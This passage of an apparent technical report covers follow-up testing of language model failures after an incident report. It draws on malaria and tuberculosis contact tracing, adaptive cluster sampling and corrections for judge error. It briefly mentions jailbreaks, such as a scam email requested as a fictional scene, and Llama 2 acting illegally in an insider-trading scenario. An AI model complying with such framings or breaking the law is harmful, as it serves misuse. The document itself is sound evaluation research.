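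Incomplete repairs may be more common in language models than in ordinary software. A programmer can often point to the line that caused a failure and explain why the new version is right, but a developer who adds a filter or more training examples can't be sure the cause is gone. AdaTest's classifier, for example, developed the opposite error after training on its known failures. A developer should test variants of the index failure again after the repair. Even if they produced no new distinct failures before the repair, they may still show that it was too narrow.

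## Testing the neighbours of a known case in disease control and survey sampling

Public-health workers were searching around known cases long before software developers were. In some of their studies, researchers also tested a random comparison group in the same way as the neighbours of known cases, a comparison that the evidence on AI mostly lacks. Survey statisticians have worked out what such a search can and can't estimate.

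### From smallpox rings to malaria testing

Sharma, Sharma and Singh (2024), in *Etymologia*, trace the idea of a ring to eighteenth-century proposals for controlling smallpox. In 1877 the English town of Leicester introduced prompt notification, isolation and quarantine of smallpox cases. During the later eradication campaign, health workers vaccinated each patient's contacts, the residents of neighbouring houses and everyone in villages within 5 km, according to the review *Smallpox*. Officials often mapped these areas as concentric circles, hence the name "ring vaccination". Bill Foege showed in West Africa that the method worked far better than vaccinating people indiscriminately, according to *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication*, a tribute to the campaign's leader.

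That success is weak evidence for follow-up testing, because the main purpose of a vaccination ring is to protect people who aren't yet infected. A malaria programme called reactive case detection is a closer match. When a clinic finds that a patient has malaria, health workers visit the patient's home and test the rest of the household, and often the neighbours too. They want to find people who carry the parasite without feeling ill and so would not come to a clinic.

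### Infection near a known case and elsewhere

Stresman, Whittaker and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Plasmodium falciparum infections clustering within households to inform household-based intervention strategies*, pooled 43 studies with about 132,600 participants. When the index patient had come to a clinic, the odds of infection among other members of the household were 4.08 times the odds in randomly selected households in the same community and 2.96 times the odds in neighbouring households. Both figures exclude the index patient, as a ring rate should.

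An odds ratio is larger than the enrichment ratio when infection is common. If 1% of the community is infected, an odds ratio of 4.08 means that about 4% of the ring is infected, an enrichment ratio of 4. If 12.9% of the community is infected, the same odds ratio means that about 38% of the ring is infected, an enrichment ratio of 2.9.

Stresman and colleagues found a higher odds ratio, 6.79, in studies where health workers had found the index cases by testing whole populations. But in these studies they included the index cases, which they had excluded from the clinic-based comparisons, and compared index households with households in which routine tests had found nobody infected, both of which raise the ratio.

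Individual studies differ far more than the pooled figures suggest. Three that used PCR, a sensitive test for the parasite's DNA, come from Zambia (*Scientific Findings of the Southern and Central Africa International Center of Excellence*), Kenya (Aidoo, Afrane and colleagues (2018), in *Reactive case detection of Plasmodium falciparum in western Kenya highlands*) and Cambodia (Hustedt, Canavati and colleagues (2016), in *Reactive case-detection of malaria in Pailin Province, Western Cambodia*):

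| Place | Ring | Infected in the ring | Infected in the comparison group | Enrichment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Zambia | Index households | 8% | 0.7% of people in random households | About 11 |
| Western Kenya | Index households and neighbours within 100 m | 25.2% | 12.9% of people in households at least 500 m away | About 2 |
| Western Cambodia | Index households and some neighbours | 1.1% | 10.5% of people in random households | About 0.1 |

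The Kenyan ratio depends on which comparison group is used. Aidoo and colleagues accepted a control household only if nobody in it had symptoms or had had confirmed malaria in the past 11 months. This probably made the controls healthier than average and the ratio too high. But only 6.9% of schoolchildren in the same area were infected, and using them as the comparison group would give a ratio of about 3.7. Aidoo and colleagues suggest that areas of high transmission may extend for several kilometres, in which case the control households were still inside one.

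The best ring size also varied. In Kenya, testing neighbours was about as productive as testing members of the index household (25.1% and 25.8% were infected). In a Zambian district, 22% of people in index households tested positive but only 5% in neighbouring households, according to *Evaluation of the operational challenges in implementing reactive screen-and-treat*. As with the rewordings of the trading prompt, testers could not have known the best size in advance.

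*Spatial and genetic clustering of Plasmodium falciparum and Plasmodium vivax infections* describes an Ethiopian study in which researchers tested 499 family members and neighbours of 18 malaria patients, and 454 family members and neighbours of 18 controls without malaria. Of the patients' neighbours, 22% reported having had malaria in the previous three weeks, compared with 4% of people in and around the control households. An AI developer could use the same rule to choose test prompts near a reported prompt and near ordinary prompts, so that the two searches differ only in their starting points.

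### When the ring did worse than random testing

Hustedt and colleagues found 17 infections among 1,596 people in their Cambodian rings and 25 among 237 people in 60 randomly selected households. The infection rate in the rings was about a tenth of the rate in the random households. They suggest that people in this province mostly caught malaria away from home, for example in forests. If so, living with a patient would be weak evidence of a person's own exposure.

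Timing also weakens the comparison. The team visited the index households throughout the study but tested the random households only at the end, so a late outbreak could have raised the background rate. Government records showed no sign of one, but most people with fever went to private providers, who did not routinely report their cases.

The two groups also had mostly different parasites. About 91% of the index patients had *Plasmodium vivax*, and so did all 17 infected people in the rings, two of whom also had *Plasmodium falciparum*. All 25 infections in the random households were *P. falciparum*. Counting only *P. vivax*, the infection rate was 1.1% in the rings and zero in the random households. But the comparison group had only 237 people, so there was about an 8% chance of finding no *P. vivax* in it even if the parasite was equally common in both groups.

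The same reversal could happen with a jailbreak. Follow-up testing after a report of scam emails might find more scam emails than random testing would, but fewer failures overall. A developer should decide before testing which failures to count.

The choice of diagnostic test also mattered. Rapid tests, which miss many light infections, found nine positive people out of 1,898 in the rings and none out of 183 in the random households. On their own, these results would suggest that the rings had more infection, though there may be too few cases to support any conclusion. A judge that catches only the most obvious AI failures could mislead developers in the same way.

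Testing in other household rings has also found few infections. In the Indian city of Chennai, health workers found four infections among 868 contacts of 18 patients, and in Nadiad they found none among 131 contacts of 20 patients. *What is the value of reactive case detection in malaria control?* reports these results along with five earlier studies, and the share of infected contacts across all seven ranged from 0% to 45%. In Aceh, Indonesia, tests of 847 people in and around patients' households found one infection, according to *Adapting reactive case detection strategies for high-risk populations*. Most of the patients had reported possible exposure in the forest, so the researchers also formed a second kind of ring from people who had shared a forest worksite or trip with a patient.

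A high yield can be as hard to interpret as a low one. *How Real-Time Case-Based Malaria Surveillance Helps Zanzibar Get a Step Closer* reports that 9.5% of 111,811 household members tested positive between 2012 and 2021. The programme had no random comparison group, and the monthly rate varied from 2.3% to 36.5%. If an AI developer's failure rates varied that much, measuring the rate near a known failure in one month and the background rate in another could greatly distort the ratio between them.

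### How many infections the rings reach

Testing around known cases may find only a small share of all infections, even when each case leads to several more. Aidoo and colleagues found about three additional infections for each index patient. However, they estimated that 12,900 of the 100,000 people in the hospital's area were infected. If health workers had followed up every confirmed case at the hospital, they would have found between 1.5% and 3.9% of those infections in a typical month. Including the area's smaller health posts would rarely have raised the share above 10%.

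The main reason is that most infected people never become index cases. *Evaluation of the operational challenges in implementing reactive screen-and-treat* gives estimates for an area of Zambia with 32,370 residents and 937 infections. About 214 of the infected people would have symptoms, 76 of those would go to a clinic, and the clinic's test would detect 73. The other 92% of infections could not start a ring, although some would be inside a ring started by another case.

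Stresman and colleagues are much more optimistic, estimating that about 75% of infections are in index households when fewer than 5% of people are infected. But they calculated this from odds ratios and assumed infection rates, not from counts of patients who reached a clinic. The Kenyan and Zambian figures are a better guide to searches that can't start until someone comes forward. AI developers who wait for incident reports have the same limitation.

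Finding more infections also doesn't guarantee less malaria. Some programmes skip the test and give drugs to everyone near a patient. *Reactive Case Detection and Treatment and Reactive Drug Administration* combined four studies of this approach and estimated that it reduced the odds of infection in the community by 22%, but the results were consistent with anything from a 48% reduction to a 17% increase.

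### Tuberculosis contacts

Tuberculosis programmes routinely examine patients' contacts. Velleca, Malekinejad and colleagues (2021) meta-analysed how many cases this finds in *The yield of tuberculosis contact investigation in low- and middle-income settings*. They hoped better estimates would help health services reach some of the roughly three million people a year whose tuberculosis goes undiagnosed or unreported. This yield is only a ring rate, like the figure from Zanzibar.

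The yield of a contact investigation depends on what investigators count. *Evaluation of TB Case Finding through Systematic Contact Investigation, Chhattisgarh, India* reports 27 cases among 1,556 household contacts, or 1.7%. Ten of those people had already gone to the health service on their own, so the home visits found only 17 new cases. Of the 312 patients whose contacts the programme investigated, 27 had at least one contact who had tuberculosis, so more than nine in ten investigations found no cases.

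In Kampala, Uganda, health workers found five cases of tuberculosis among 287 contacts, which is also 1.7%. But only 26 of the 131 contacts who needed further examination completed it, according to *Drop-out from the tuberculosis contact investigation cascade*. The five cases were 19% of those 26. If tuberculosis was equally common among the 105 who dropped out, the true rate among all 287 contacts was about 9%. Similarly, AI testers who can't complete every planned test should report how many they finished and not count the rest as passes.

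### Infection and shared causes

Disease rings have an advantage that most AI rings lack, because infection spreads. A patient's relatives may have malaria because mosquitoes carried the parasite from the patient, who is the index case. Cases can then increase while health workers organise a visit, and early treatment can prevent some of them.

Related prompts usually fail because they share a cause, not because one makes the next fail, and both would have failed before anyone reported either. Blocking the reported prompt therefore leaves the other failures in place. A closer parallel is a group of workers who all caught malaria in the same forest. A useful ring would include the people who had worked there, even if they lived far apart, just as Anthropic's most productive ring was built around internet access.

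Some AI failures do spread, as when agents in the AI Security Institute's cyber test reused what an earlier agent had left behind. People can also copy a jailbreak they see online. In such cases it makes sense to quickly trace who or what had contact with the first failure.

### Adaptive cluster sampling

None of these programmes started from a random sample of the population, so they couldn't estimate how common infection was from the rings alone. Thompson's *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (1989 preprint, published in 1990) developed a method that allows both a local search and an estimate for the whole population.

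The tester draws *n* cases at random from a list of *N*. If a case meets a chosen condition, the tester adds all its neighbours to the sample, then repeats this for the added cases until no new case meets the condition. In Thompson's illustration, the cases are 400 squares on a map and the condition is that a square contains at least one object, such as an animal or a mineral deposit. A first sample of 10 squares grows to 45.

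For the chatbot company, the list could be 10,000 logged conversations, and the condition could be that a conversation failed. A *network* is a group of failing conversations connected through their neighbours, so drawing any one of them leads the tester to all the others. An *edge unit* is a conversation that passes but is a neighbour of one that fails. If the tester draws an edge unit, they don't go on to test its neighbours, because they follow up only failures. Thompson treats every passing conversation as a network of one.

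This method limits how a developer can define closeness. If A is a neighbour of B, then B has to be a neighbour of A. A rule that includes all conversations above a certain similarity meets this requirement, but one that picks the five most similar conversations does not, since A can be among B's five while B is not among A's. The neighbours also have to come from the list of logged conversations. A reworded prompt that no user sent may help to locate a cause, but it should not be counted in an estimate of how often the logged conversations failed. If a prompt fails only some of the time, the tester may miss a link and mistake one network for two.

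The simplest estimate, the share of failures in the final sample, is badly biased because the tester sought out failures. For this reason, *Adaptive Cluster Sampling for Estimating a Mean*, from the US government laboratory PNNL, recommends against taking an ordinary average of the full sample. An average of only the first *n* cases is unbiased but ignores the follow-up results. Thompson gives two unbiased estimators that use them.

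The first replaces each outcome in the first sample with the average outcome in its network:

estimated mean = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *n*

Here *w*ᵢ is the mean outcome in the network that contains the *i*th case of the first sample. If two cases in the first sample belong to the same network, that network's mean counts twice. This is a modified Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which can be called a "network-mean estimator".

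The second is a modified Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It counts each network once and gives more weight to networks that the first sample was likely to miss:

estimated mean = (1 / *N*) × Σ *T*ⱼ / *α*ⱼ

The sum covers the networks that the first sample hit, and *T*ⱼ is the total of the outcomes in network *j*. The chance of hitting a network with *m*ⱼ members is

*α*ⱼ = 1 − C(*N* − *m*ⱼ, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

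where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

Both estimators leave out edge units unless they were in the first sample. *Snowball sampling from graphs* (2020) explains that the tester can't always calculate an edge unit's chance of selection, because the unit may border a network that the sample never reached. Leaving them out does not matter for pass-or-fail outcomes, since a pass adds nothing to the total.

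### When the network-mean estimator helps

Follow-up tests add to the number of cases tested, so the fair comparison is with a simple random sample of the same final size, *n*\*. Let *S*² be the variance of the outcomes across all *N* cases. Part of it comes from differences between networks, and the rest, *W*, comes from differences within them. *W* is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome and its network's mean, divided by *N* − 1.

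The network-mean estimator removes the within-network part, because it replaces every outcome with a network mean. Its variance is

(1/*n* − 1/*N*) × (*S*² − *W*)

A simple random sample of *n*\* cases has a variance of

(1/*n*\* − 1/*N*) × *S*²

The first expression is smaller than the second when

(1/*n* − 1/*n*\*) × *S*² < (1/*n* − 1/*N*) × *W*

The left side is the precision the tester loses by following leads instead of drawing more random cases, and the right side is the precision gained by averaging within networks. The method therefore helps if outcomes vary enough inside each network and the follow-up doesn't make the sample much larger.

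*W* is zero when the outcomes are pass or fail and the tester follows up every failure. Every member of a failing network has the outcome 1, so the network's mean is also 1, and replacing a 1 in the first sample with that mean changes nothing, whatever the network's size. The right side of the condition is then zero, but the left side is positive because *n*\* is larger than *n*. The estimator therefore can't beat a random sample of the same final size, even though the follow-up may have found many more failures.

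Comparing samples with the same initial size hides this. For pass-or-fail outcomes, the adaptive and traditional estimates then have equal variance, even though the adaptive tester has also run the follow-up tests. *Estimation of relative efficiency of adaptive cluster vs traditional sampling designs* (2013) incorrectly states that the adaptive estimate always has the lower variance in such comparisons. Adaptive sampling can still be worthwhile if neighbours are much cheaper to test than new random cases, as they may be in a field survey where researchers have to travel.

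Thompson's examples confirm the result. He first estimated the average number of objects per square, then used the same map but recorded only whether each square had any objects. The first sample had 50 squares, and the final sample averaged 76. Compared with a random sample of 76 squares, the network-mean estimator had 15% less variance for the counts and 64% more for presence or absence.

A developer could avoid the problem by scoring how severe each failure is. In the example in the next part, where *N* is 10,000, *n* is 200 and *n*\* is about 370, the network-mean estimator helps only if *W* is more than 47% of *S*². Suppose passes score 0 and there are 100 failures, all in one network. If half the failures score 1 and half score 10, *W* is only about 40% of *S*², so the estimator doesn't help. If 90 score 1 and ten score 10, *W* is about 67% of *S*², and the estimator has 38% less variance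 than the random sample. A severity score is therefore most useful when a network contains mainly mild failures and a few serious ones.

### A worked example with 100 failures

Suppose 100 of the company's 10,000 conversations fail. All 100 form one network, with 100 passing conversations as edge units. The company draws 200 conversations at random and follows up every failure.

The chance that the first sample misses the network is C(9,900, 200) / C(10,000, 200), or about 0.131, so the chance that it hits the network is about 0.869. On average the company tests 86.9 failing conversations, 87.1 edge units and 196 others, or 370 in total. The average for edge units is slightly higher than for failing conversations because the first sample can include an edge unit without hitting the network. The final sample has about 396 conversations if the company hits the network and 200 if it doesn't.

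| Method | Average number of tests | Average failures found | Chance of finding no failures | Standard error of the estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 370 | 3.7 | 2% | 0.51 percentage points |
| Adaptive, network-mean estimator | 370 | 87 | 13% | 0.70 percentage points |
| Adaptive, Horvitz–Thompson estimator | 370 | 87 | 13% | 0.39 percentage points |

When the adaptive search finds the network, about 25% of the conversations in the final sample are failures, although the true rate is 1%. The network-mean estimator corrects this bias, but its variance is about 88% higher than that of the estimate from the random sample. It depends only on how many failures happened to be in the first 200 conversations, so the later tests don't improve it.

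The Horvitz–Thompson estimator does better because it uses the network's size and ignores how many times the first sample hit it. The estimate is 100 / 0.869 = 115 failures, or 1.15%, if the sample hits the network, and zero if it misses. The variance of the estimated total is 100² × 0.131 / 0.869, or about 1,511, which is 41% lower than the 2,577 for a random sample of 370. A random sample would need about 615 conversations to be equally precise.

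However, the estimate is never right. About 87% of the time it is 15% too high, and the rest of the time it is zero, which suggests that nothing is wrong. The estimator is unbiased only in that these errors cancel out over many repetitions. A developer who runs the test once should be careful with the standard error, particularly after finding no failures.

The advantage also requires a large enough first sample. If the company started with 50 conversations, it would find the network only about 40% of the time and test about 128 conversations on average. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator would have twice the variance of an estimate from a random sample of 128. Likewise, in Thompson's presence-or-absence example, the estimator did worse than random sampling when the first sample was small, matched it when the first sample was about 50 squares, and had only about a tenth of its variance at 200.

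The networks also have to be large. Zhang (2020), in *Sampling designs for epidemic prevalence estimation*, simulated a population of 100,000 with 1,000 infected people and a first sample of 1,000. Compared with the first sample alone, tracing the contacts of infected people reduced the variance by 42% if they formed networks of 100, 4% for networks of ten and 1% for pairs.

Some of the 42% reflects the larger final sample. Tracing raised the average size to 1,631 people, and a random sample of 1,630 was about as precise. Zhang's sizes also appear to leave out uninfected contacts who were not in the first sample. On average, the 990 uninfected people in the first sample and the roughly 634 infected people that tracing reaches add up to about 1,624, close to the full 1,631. In practice, health workers would also have to test many uninfected contacts, which would make tracing look less efficient.

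If one repair would fix all 100 conversations, they count as one distinct failure. The random sample of 370 finds that failure about 98% of the time, and the adaptive search finds it about 87% of the time. The adaptive search finds 23 times as many failing conversations but is more likely to miss the failure altogether.

### Why an incident report is not a random first sample

Using either of Thompson's estimators requires knowing how likely the first sample was to hit each network, but the chances don't have to be equal. Zhang also considers first samples in which an infected person is twice as likely to be selected as an uninfected one, which roughly halves the variance before any tracing begins. A company could sample high-risk conversations at a higher rate and correct for the difference, as long as it recorded the rates.

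An incident report has no such recorded chance, because it depends on someone noticing the failure and deciding to report it. Reported cases may also be unusual. For example, a ring around a patient who goes to a clinic may have a higher infection rate than one around a typical infected person. *Clustering of malaria in households in the Greater Mekong Subregion* reports that more than one person was infected in 65% of households where someone had malaria symptoms, compared with 44% of households with a symptomless infection.

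Suppose a report leads the company to the same network of 100 failures. If such a network were certain to produce a report, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of total failures would be 100. If it had only a 10% chance, the estimate would be 1,000. The follow-up tests are identical in both cases, so the company can't use them to tell which estimate is right.

Without a random sample, the company therefore can't estimate its background rate, the total number of failures or the number of networks it hasn't found. It also can't calculate an enrichment ratio, or the share of all failures that a repair would remove. Even if it searches only part of the network, it can still measure the ring rate, describe how far the network extends, and conclude that at least 100 of the logged conversations failed. In Thompson's design, by contrast, stopping early would change which failures the estimators can use.

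A separate random sample would fill most of the gap. After testing all 200 conversations in the network and its edge, the company can draw a random sample from the other 9,800. If 0.5% of that sample fails, the estimated total is 100 + 9,800 × 0.005 = 149 failures. Starting the search from the report does not bias this estimate, because the company has tested all of those 200 conversations and knows the chance of selecting each of the others.

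## Designing a follow-up test that can answer the question

To show how much an incident report helps, a developer has to run random tests alongside the follow-up tests. A valid comparison needs seven steps, in the order below. Each step was missing from at least one of the earlier cases.

| Step | An earlier case that lacked it |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the rule for the ring before testing | The 29 accounts in Bangladesh, some of which investigators may have connected because of the misuse itself |
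| 2. Send the index prompt again many times | The CERT Coordination Center's notice, which omits how often each jailbreak worked |
| 3. Test successive rings, from near to far | Anthropic's transcript reviews, which went from about 141,000 runs to about 481 million transcripts |
| 4. Test an equal number of random cases from logged use | The experiments with the insider-trading prompt, which included no random prompts |
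| 5. Judge both groups blind | Anthropic's wide scan, whose staff already knew what four of the failures looked like |
| 6. Group the failures by cause | The red-teaming of Gopher, which measured variety mainly by wording |
| 7. Widen the ring only where its failure rate stays above the background rate | The Cambodian malaria study, which tested random households only at the end |

### Choosing the ring and the random cases

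Before testing, the developer should write down which cases belong to the ring, how many to run, how many replies to collect for each prompt and what counts as a failure. For the company whose chatbot wrote a scam email as a scene in a novel, the ring could be 200 other forbidden requests from a fixed list, each put in the same fictional frame, with one reply per request. The company also has to check that the requests on the list really are forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a published test set treats as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. Complying with only one of them would clearly have broken the policy, and seven were borderline.

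A tester can't use the same cases to choose a ring and to measure its failure rate, because the ring with the most failures may have had so many by chance. The company could choose the rule using half of its incidents and measure the rate on the other half, much as Wang and Chen did with early and later training attempts.

The next step is to send the index prompt again. If it triggers the failure about once in 100 tries, the company needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The test should use the same settings as the product. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make its average score harder to estimate.

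Repeated tries of the unaltered prompt are also the baseline that any new wording has to beat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, with a similar number of tries, reported 88% for the best method on this model and less than 60% for most of the others.

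The rings then go from near to far. The nearest could hold rewordings of the reported prompt, the next could hold other requests in the same frame, and the farthest could hold other kinds of role-play. Each ring should exclude the cases in the rings inside it. Otherwise a high failure rate close to the reported prompt would also raise the rates of the outer rings.

The random cases should come from logged conversations in the same weeks, since the malaria figures from Zanzibar showed how much a rate can change between months. The company should run the random and ring prompts on the same model with the same number of tries. If it rewords the ring prompts, it should reword the random ones in the same way.

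To learn whether knowing about the incident helped testers choose the ring, the company would also need a third group of high-risk cases, chosen by someone who hadn't heard of the incident. Anthropic's July review had no such group.

### Judging the results and widening the ring

To keep the judge blind, the company can mix the outputs of both groups and remove the labels. A judge that sees the fictional frame will still recognise many ring cases, so it is better to show the judge only the reply and a plain version of the request. People who check the judge's work shouldn't see its verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which biases labellers towards agreeing with it.

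The company should also group failures by cause before anyone learns which set of tests each failure came from. One way is to try a repair and see which failures disappear. Without this grouping, a search that keeps finding the same failure, like the Gopher question generator whose questions settled on the word "invisible", would look better than one that finds several different failures.

The plan should also include a rule for widening the ring. A reasonable rule is to move outwards if 200 tests produce two or more failures. This would happen only about 2% of the time at a background failure rate of 0.1%, but about 98% of the time in a ring with a 3% failure rate. The rule is less sensitive to rates closer to the background. A ring with a 1% failure rate would reach the threshold about 60% of the time, and one with a 0.3% rate only about 12% of the time.

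The company has to stop at 200 tests for this to work. If it continues to 1,000 to look for a second failure, it will find one about 26% of the time even at the background rate. Running a few tests further from the known failure may also make sense, whatever the result, because failures don't always become rarer with distance. Llama 2, for example, broke the law more often as the trading prompt got longer.

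### A worked example with 20 incidents

Suppose the company follows up 20 incidents and runs 200 ring tests and 200 random tests for each. The ring rate is 3% and the background rate is 0.1%. The 4,000 ring tests find 120 failures and the 4,000 random tests find four, so the enrichment ratio is 30.

These numbers look more certain than they are, because tests around the same incident tend to pass or fail together. The usual formula for the design effect is

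design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of tests per incident and *ρ* is the correlation between two tests around the same incident. If *ρ* is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.2 = 40.8. Dividing 4,000 by 40.8 gives about 98, so the ring tests tell us as much about the average ring rate as 98 independent tests would.

The assumed correlation of 0.2 is plausible. The trading scenario, which had four company names with 300 runs each and a design effect close to 60, implies about the same value. Miller found comparable correlations in ordinary test questions. In a set of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, accounting for the correlation between translations of the same question made the standard error 1.88 times as large. The design effect is the square of that figure, about 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28.

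With a correlation of 0.2, one ring could contain 70 of the 120 failures, five others the remaining 50, and the other 14 none. If the company had not received the report behind those 70 failures, its ring rate would have been 1.3% and its enrichment ratio 13.

The analysis should therefore count incidents rather than prompts. The company wants to know what follow-up testing will find after the next incident, and its 4,000 prompts provide only 20 examples of that. In this example, follow-up testing found further failures after six of the 20 incidents, or 30%. With so few incidents, the true share could plausibly be from 12% to 54%.

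More tests around the same incidents would barely help. Doubling the tests to 400 per incident raises the equivalent number of independent tests from 98 to 99, while spreading the original 4,000 tests over 40 incidents, with 100 each, raises it to about 192. Incidents that share a source may not be independent either. Anthropic's four incidents all came from one supplier's test environments, so an analyst should treat them as one group.

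The company can still be confident that failures cluster around some of its incidents. At the background rate, only about two in a million rings of 200 tests would contain five or more failures, yet six of the company's rings did. The size of the average effect is much less certain. An approximate 95% interval for the enrichment ratio runs from about 7 to 130, partly because the random group contains only four failures.

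A bootstrap can produce such an interval without the formula. The analyst draws 20 incidents at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, recalculates the ratio, and does this thousands of times. In this example, about 36% of the draws would leave out the incident with 70 failures, so the results would show how much the ratio depends on that incident. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method with 82 scientific papers as the units. In each of 10,000 rounds, it also drew new values for the judge's error rates, so the interval also reflected uncertainty in those rates.

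Grouping failures by cause could change the conclusion. If the failures around each of the six incidents have the same cause as that incident's index failure, the 120 ring failures include no new distinct failures, while the four random failures could include up to four.

### When the judge makes mistakes

So far the example has assumed a perfect judge. If *r* is the true failure rate, *s* is the share of real failures that the judge catches and *f* is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags, then

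flagged rate = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

A judge that catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of good outputs would add about 39 false alarms to the 120 real failures in the rings, and about 40 to the four in the random group. The apparent enrichment ratio would fall from 30 (120 to 4) to 3.6 (159 to 44). The rule for widening the ring would also fail, because a ring with no real failures would reach the threshold of two flags about 60% of the time.

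*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low failure rates and understates high ones. The judge's errors cancel out when the true rate is *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*), where *f* is the share of good outputs it wrongly flags and *s* is the share of failures it catches. For a judge that wrongly flags 1% of good outputs and misses 20% of failures, that rate is 4.8%, far above most background rates. Judge error will therefore usually inflate the background rate and make follow-up testing look less useful than it is.

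If the company knows the judge's error rates, it can reverse the formula. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives this correction, which dates from 1978:

estimated failure rate = (flagged rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With the exact error rates, the correction restores the ratio of 30. In practice, the company has to estimate those rates from outputs that people have labelled, which is very difficult when failures are rare. If the judge wrongly flags ten of 1,000 good outputs, its true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The flagged rate in the random group is 1.1%, so the corrected background rate could be 0.6% or fall below zero.

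Impossible results like this occurred in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, where three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue were negative because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets negative results to zero, but a background rate of zero would make the enrichment ratio infinite. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. For example, if *s* is 60% and *f* is 40%, the formula divides by 0.2, which multiplies any error in the flagged rate by five.

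A simpler remedy is to have people read every flagged output. The example has only about 203, and removing the false alarms restores the counts of 120 and four.

This doesn't recover the failures that the judge missed. If the judge misses the same share in both groups, the ratio doesn't change. But a company may have adjusted its judge to recognise the reported failure. If the judge catches 90% of failures in the rings and 45% in the random group, a true ratio of 30 will appear to be 60.

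A judge that is equally accurate on both groups can still make their failure rates look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, their measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. The company should therefore measure missed failures and false alarms separately in each group. It could measure missed failures by adding known failures of several kinds to both groups and counting how many the judge catches.

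### Dividing the budget

An equal split between random tests and tests near the known failure suits an experiment on whether follow-up testing works. In routine use, it would put half of the tests where few failures occur. Routine testing can use a much smaller random share, because one random sample can provide the background rate for every incident in the same period, as long as the judge and the definition of failure stay the same.

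Tax authorities face a similar choice. The US Internal Revenue Service audits suspicious tax returns to recover money, and random ones to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, simulated several ways of combining the two kinds of audit, with 600 audits a year. They used returns from 2006 to 2014 that the agency had already audited, so they could compare each estimate with the true average.

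| Selection of returns | Tax recovered | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the error between simulations | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 points | 36.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from a model trained on all audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5 points | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4 points | 38.3% |
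| Chance of an audit rises with predicted risk | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0 points | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 points | 53.1% |

With no random audits after the first two years, the estimate was off by 16.4% on average. Choosing 10% of audits at random cut this error by a factor of more than 2.5, and the difference in tax recovered was small enough to be due to chance. Estimating from the random audits alone removes the bias in principle, but with only 60 of them a year, individual estimates varied widely.

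The risk-weighted method gives every return a known chance of selection, so it can use the same kind of correction as adaptive cluster sampling. The chatbot company could give conversations that resemble the index failure a 10% chance of being tested and all others a 0.1% chance. Each failure in the first group would then count as 10, and each failure in the second as 1,000. These large weights make the estimate vary more from sample to sample than one from a fully random sample.

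The tax simulations may understate the risk of choosing no follow-up tests at random. The model predicted underpayment from 500 details of each return, so even its targeted audits covered many kinds of taxpayer, while tests near a single failure cover a much narrower range of cases.

If the company in the worked example put all 8,000 tests into rings, it would expect to find 240 failures. But it could not estimate a background rate or an enrichment ratio, and it could easily overlook a different problem. Moving 800 tests to the random group would reduce the expected number of ring failures by about 24. The random tests have a 45% chance of finding no failures, but that result would still suggest a background rate below about 0.4%. A ring rate of 3% would then be at least about eight times the background rate.

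The company can also estimate the ring rate with fewer tests. With a correlation of 0.2, the first 20 tests around each of the 20 incidents provide as much information about the average ring rate as 83 independent tests, compared with 98 if it runs all 200 around each incident. It could therefore run 20 tests in every ring, calculate the ring rate from those, and run the remaining tests in the rings where failures turned up. The later tests would find more failures, but including them would inflate the ring rate because the company chose those rings for their failures.

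### Retesting after a fix

Suppose the company repairs the chatbot, runs 300 new tests in the ring and finds no failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a rule for such results. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. For 300 tests, that is about 1%. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be only about 5%.

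A clean result is stronger evidence that the repair worked if the failure rate was higher before it. At the earlier ring rate of 3%, 300 independent tests would all pass only about once in 10,000 times, so a clean result means the failure rate has almost certainly fallen. A clean result on 300 random conversations would be very weak evidence, because at a background rate of 0.1% it would happen 74% of the time without any repair. The company would need about 3,000 clean random tests to conclude that the background rate is below 0.1%.

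The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 300 tests consist of ten rewordings sent 30 times each, and the correlation is again 0.2, the design effect is 6.8. The tests then provide only as much information as about 44 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 7%.

A clean result can be meaningless if the judge misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in agents that carry out transactions for customers. It argues that when such a judge reports a failure rate of 0%, the true rate could be anything unless people also label replies separately. If the company knew that its judge caught 20% of failures of this kind, 300 clean tests would put the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 5%. After a repair, people should therefore read some of the replies that the judge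 passed.

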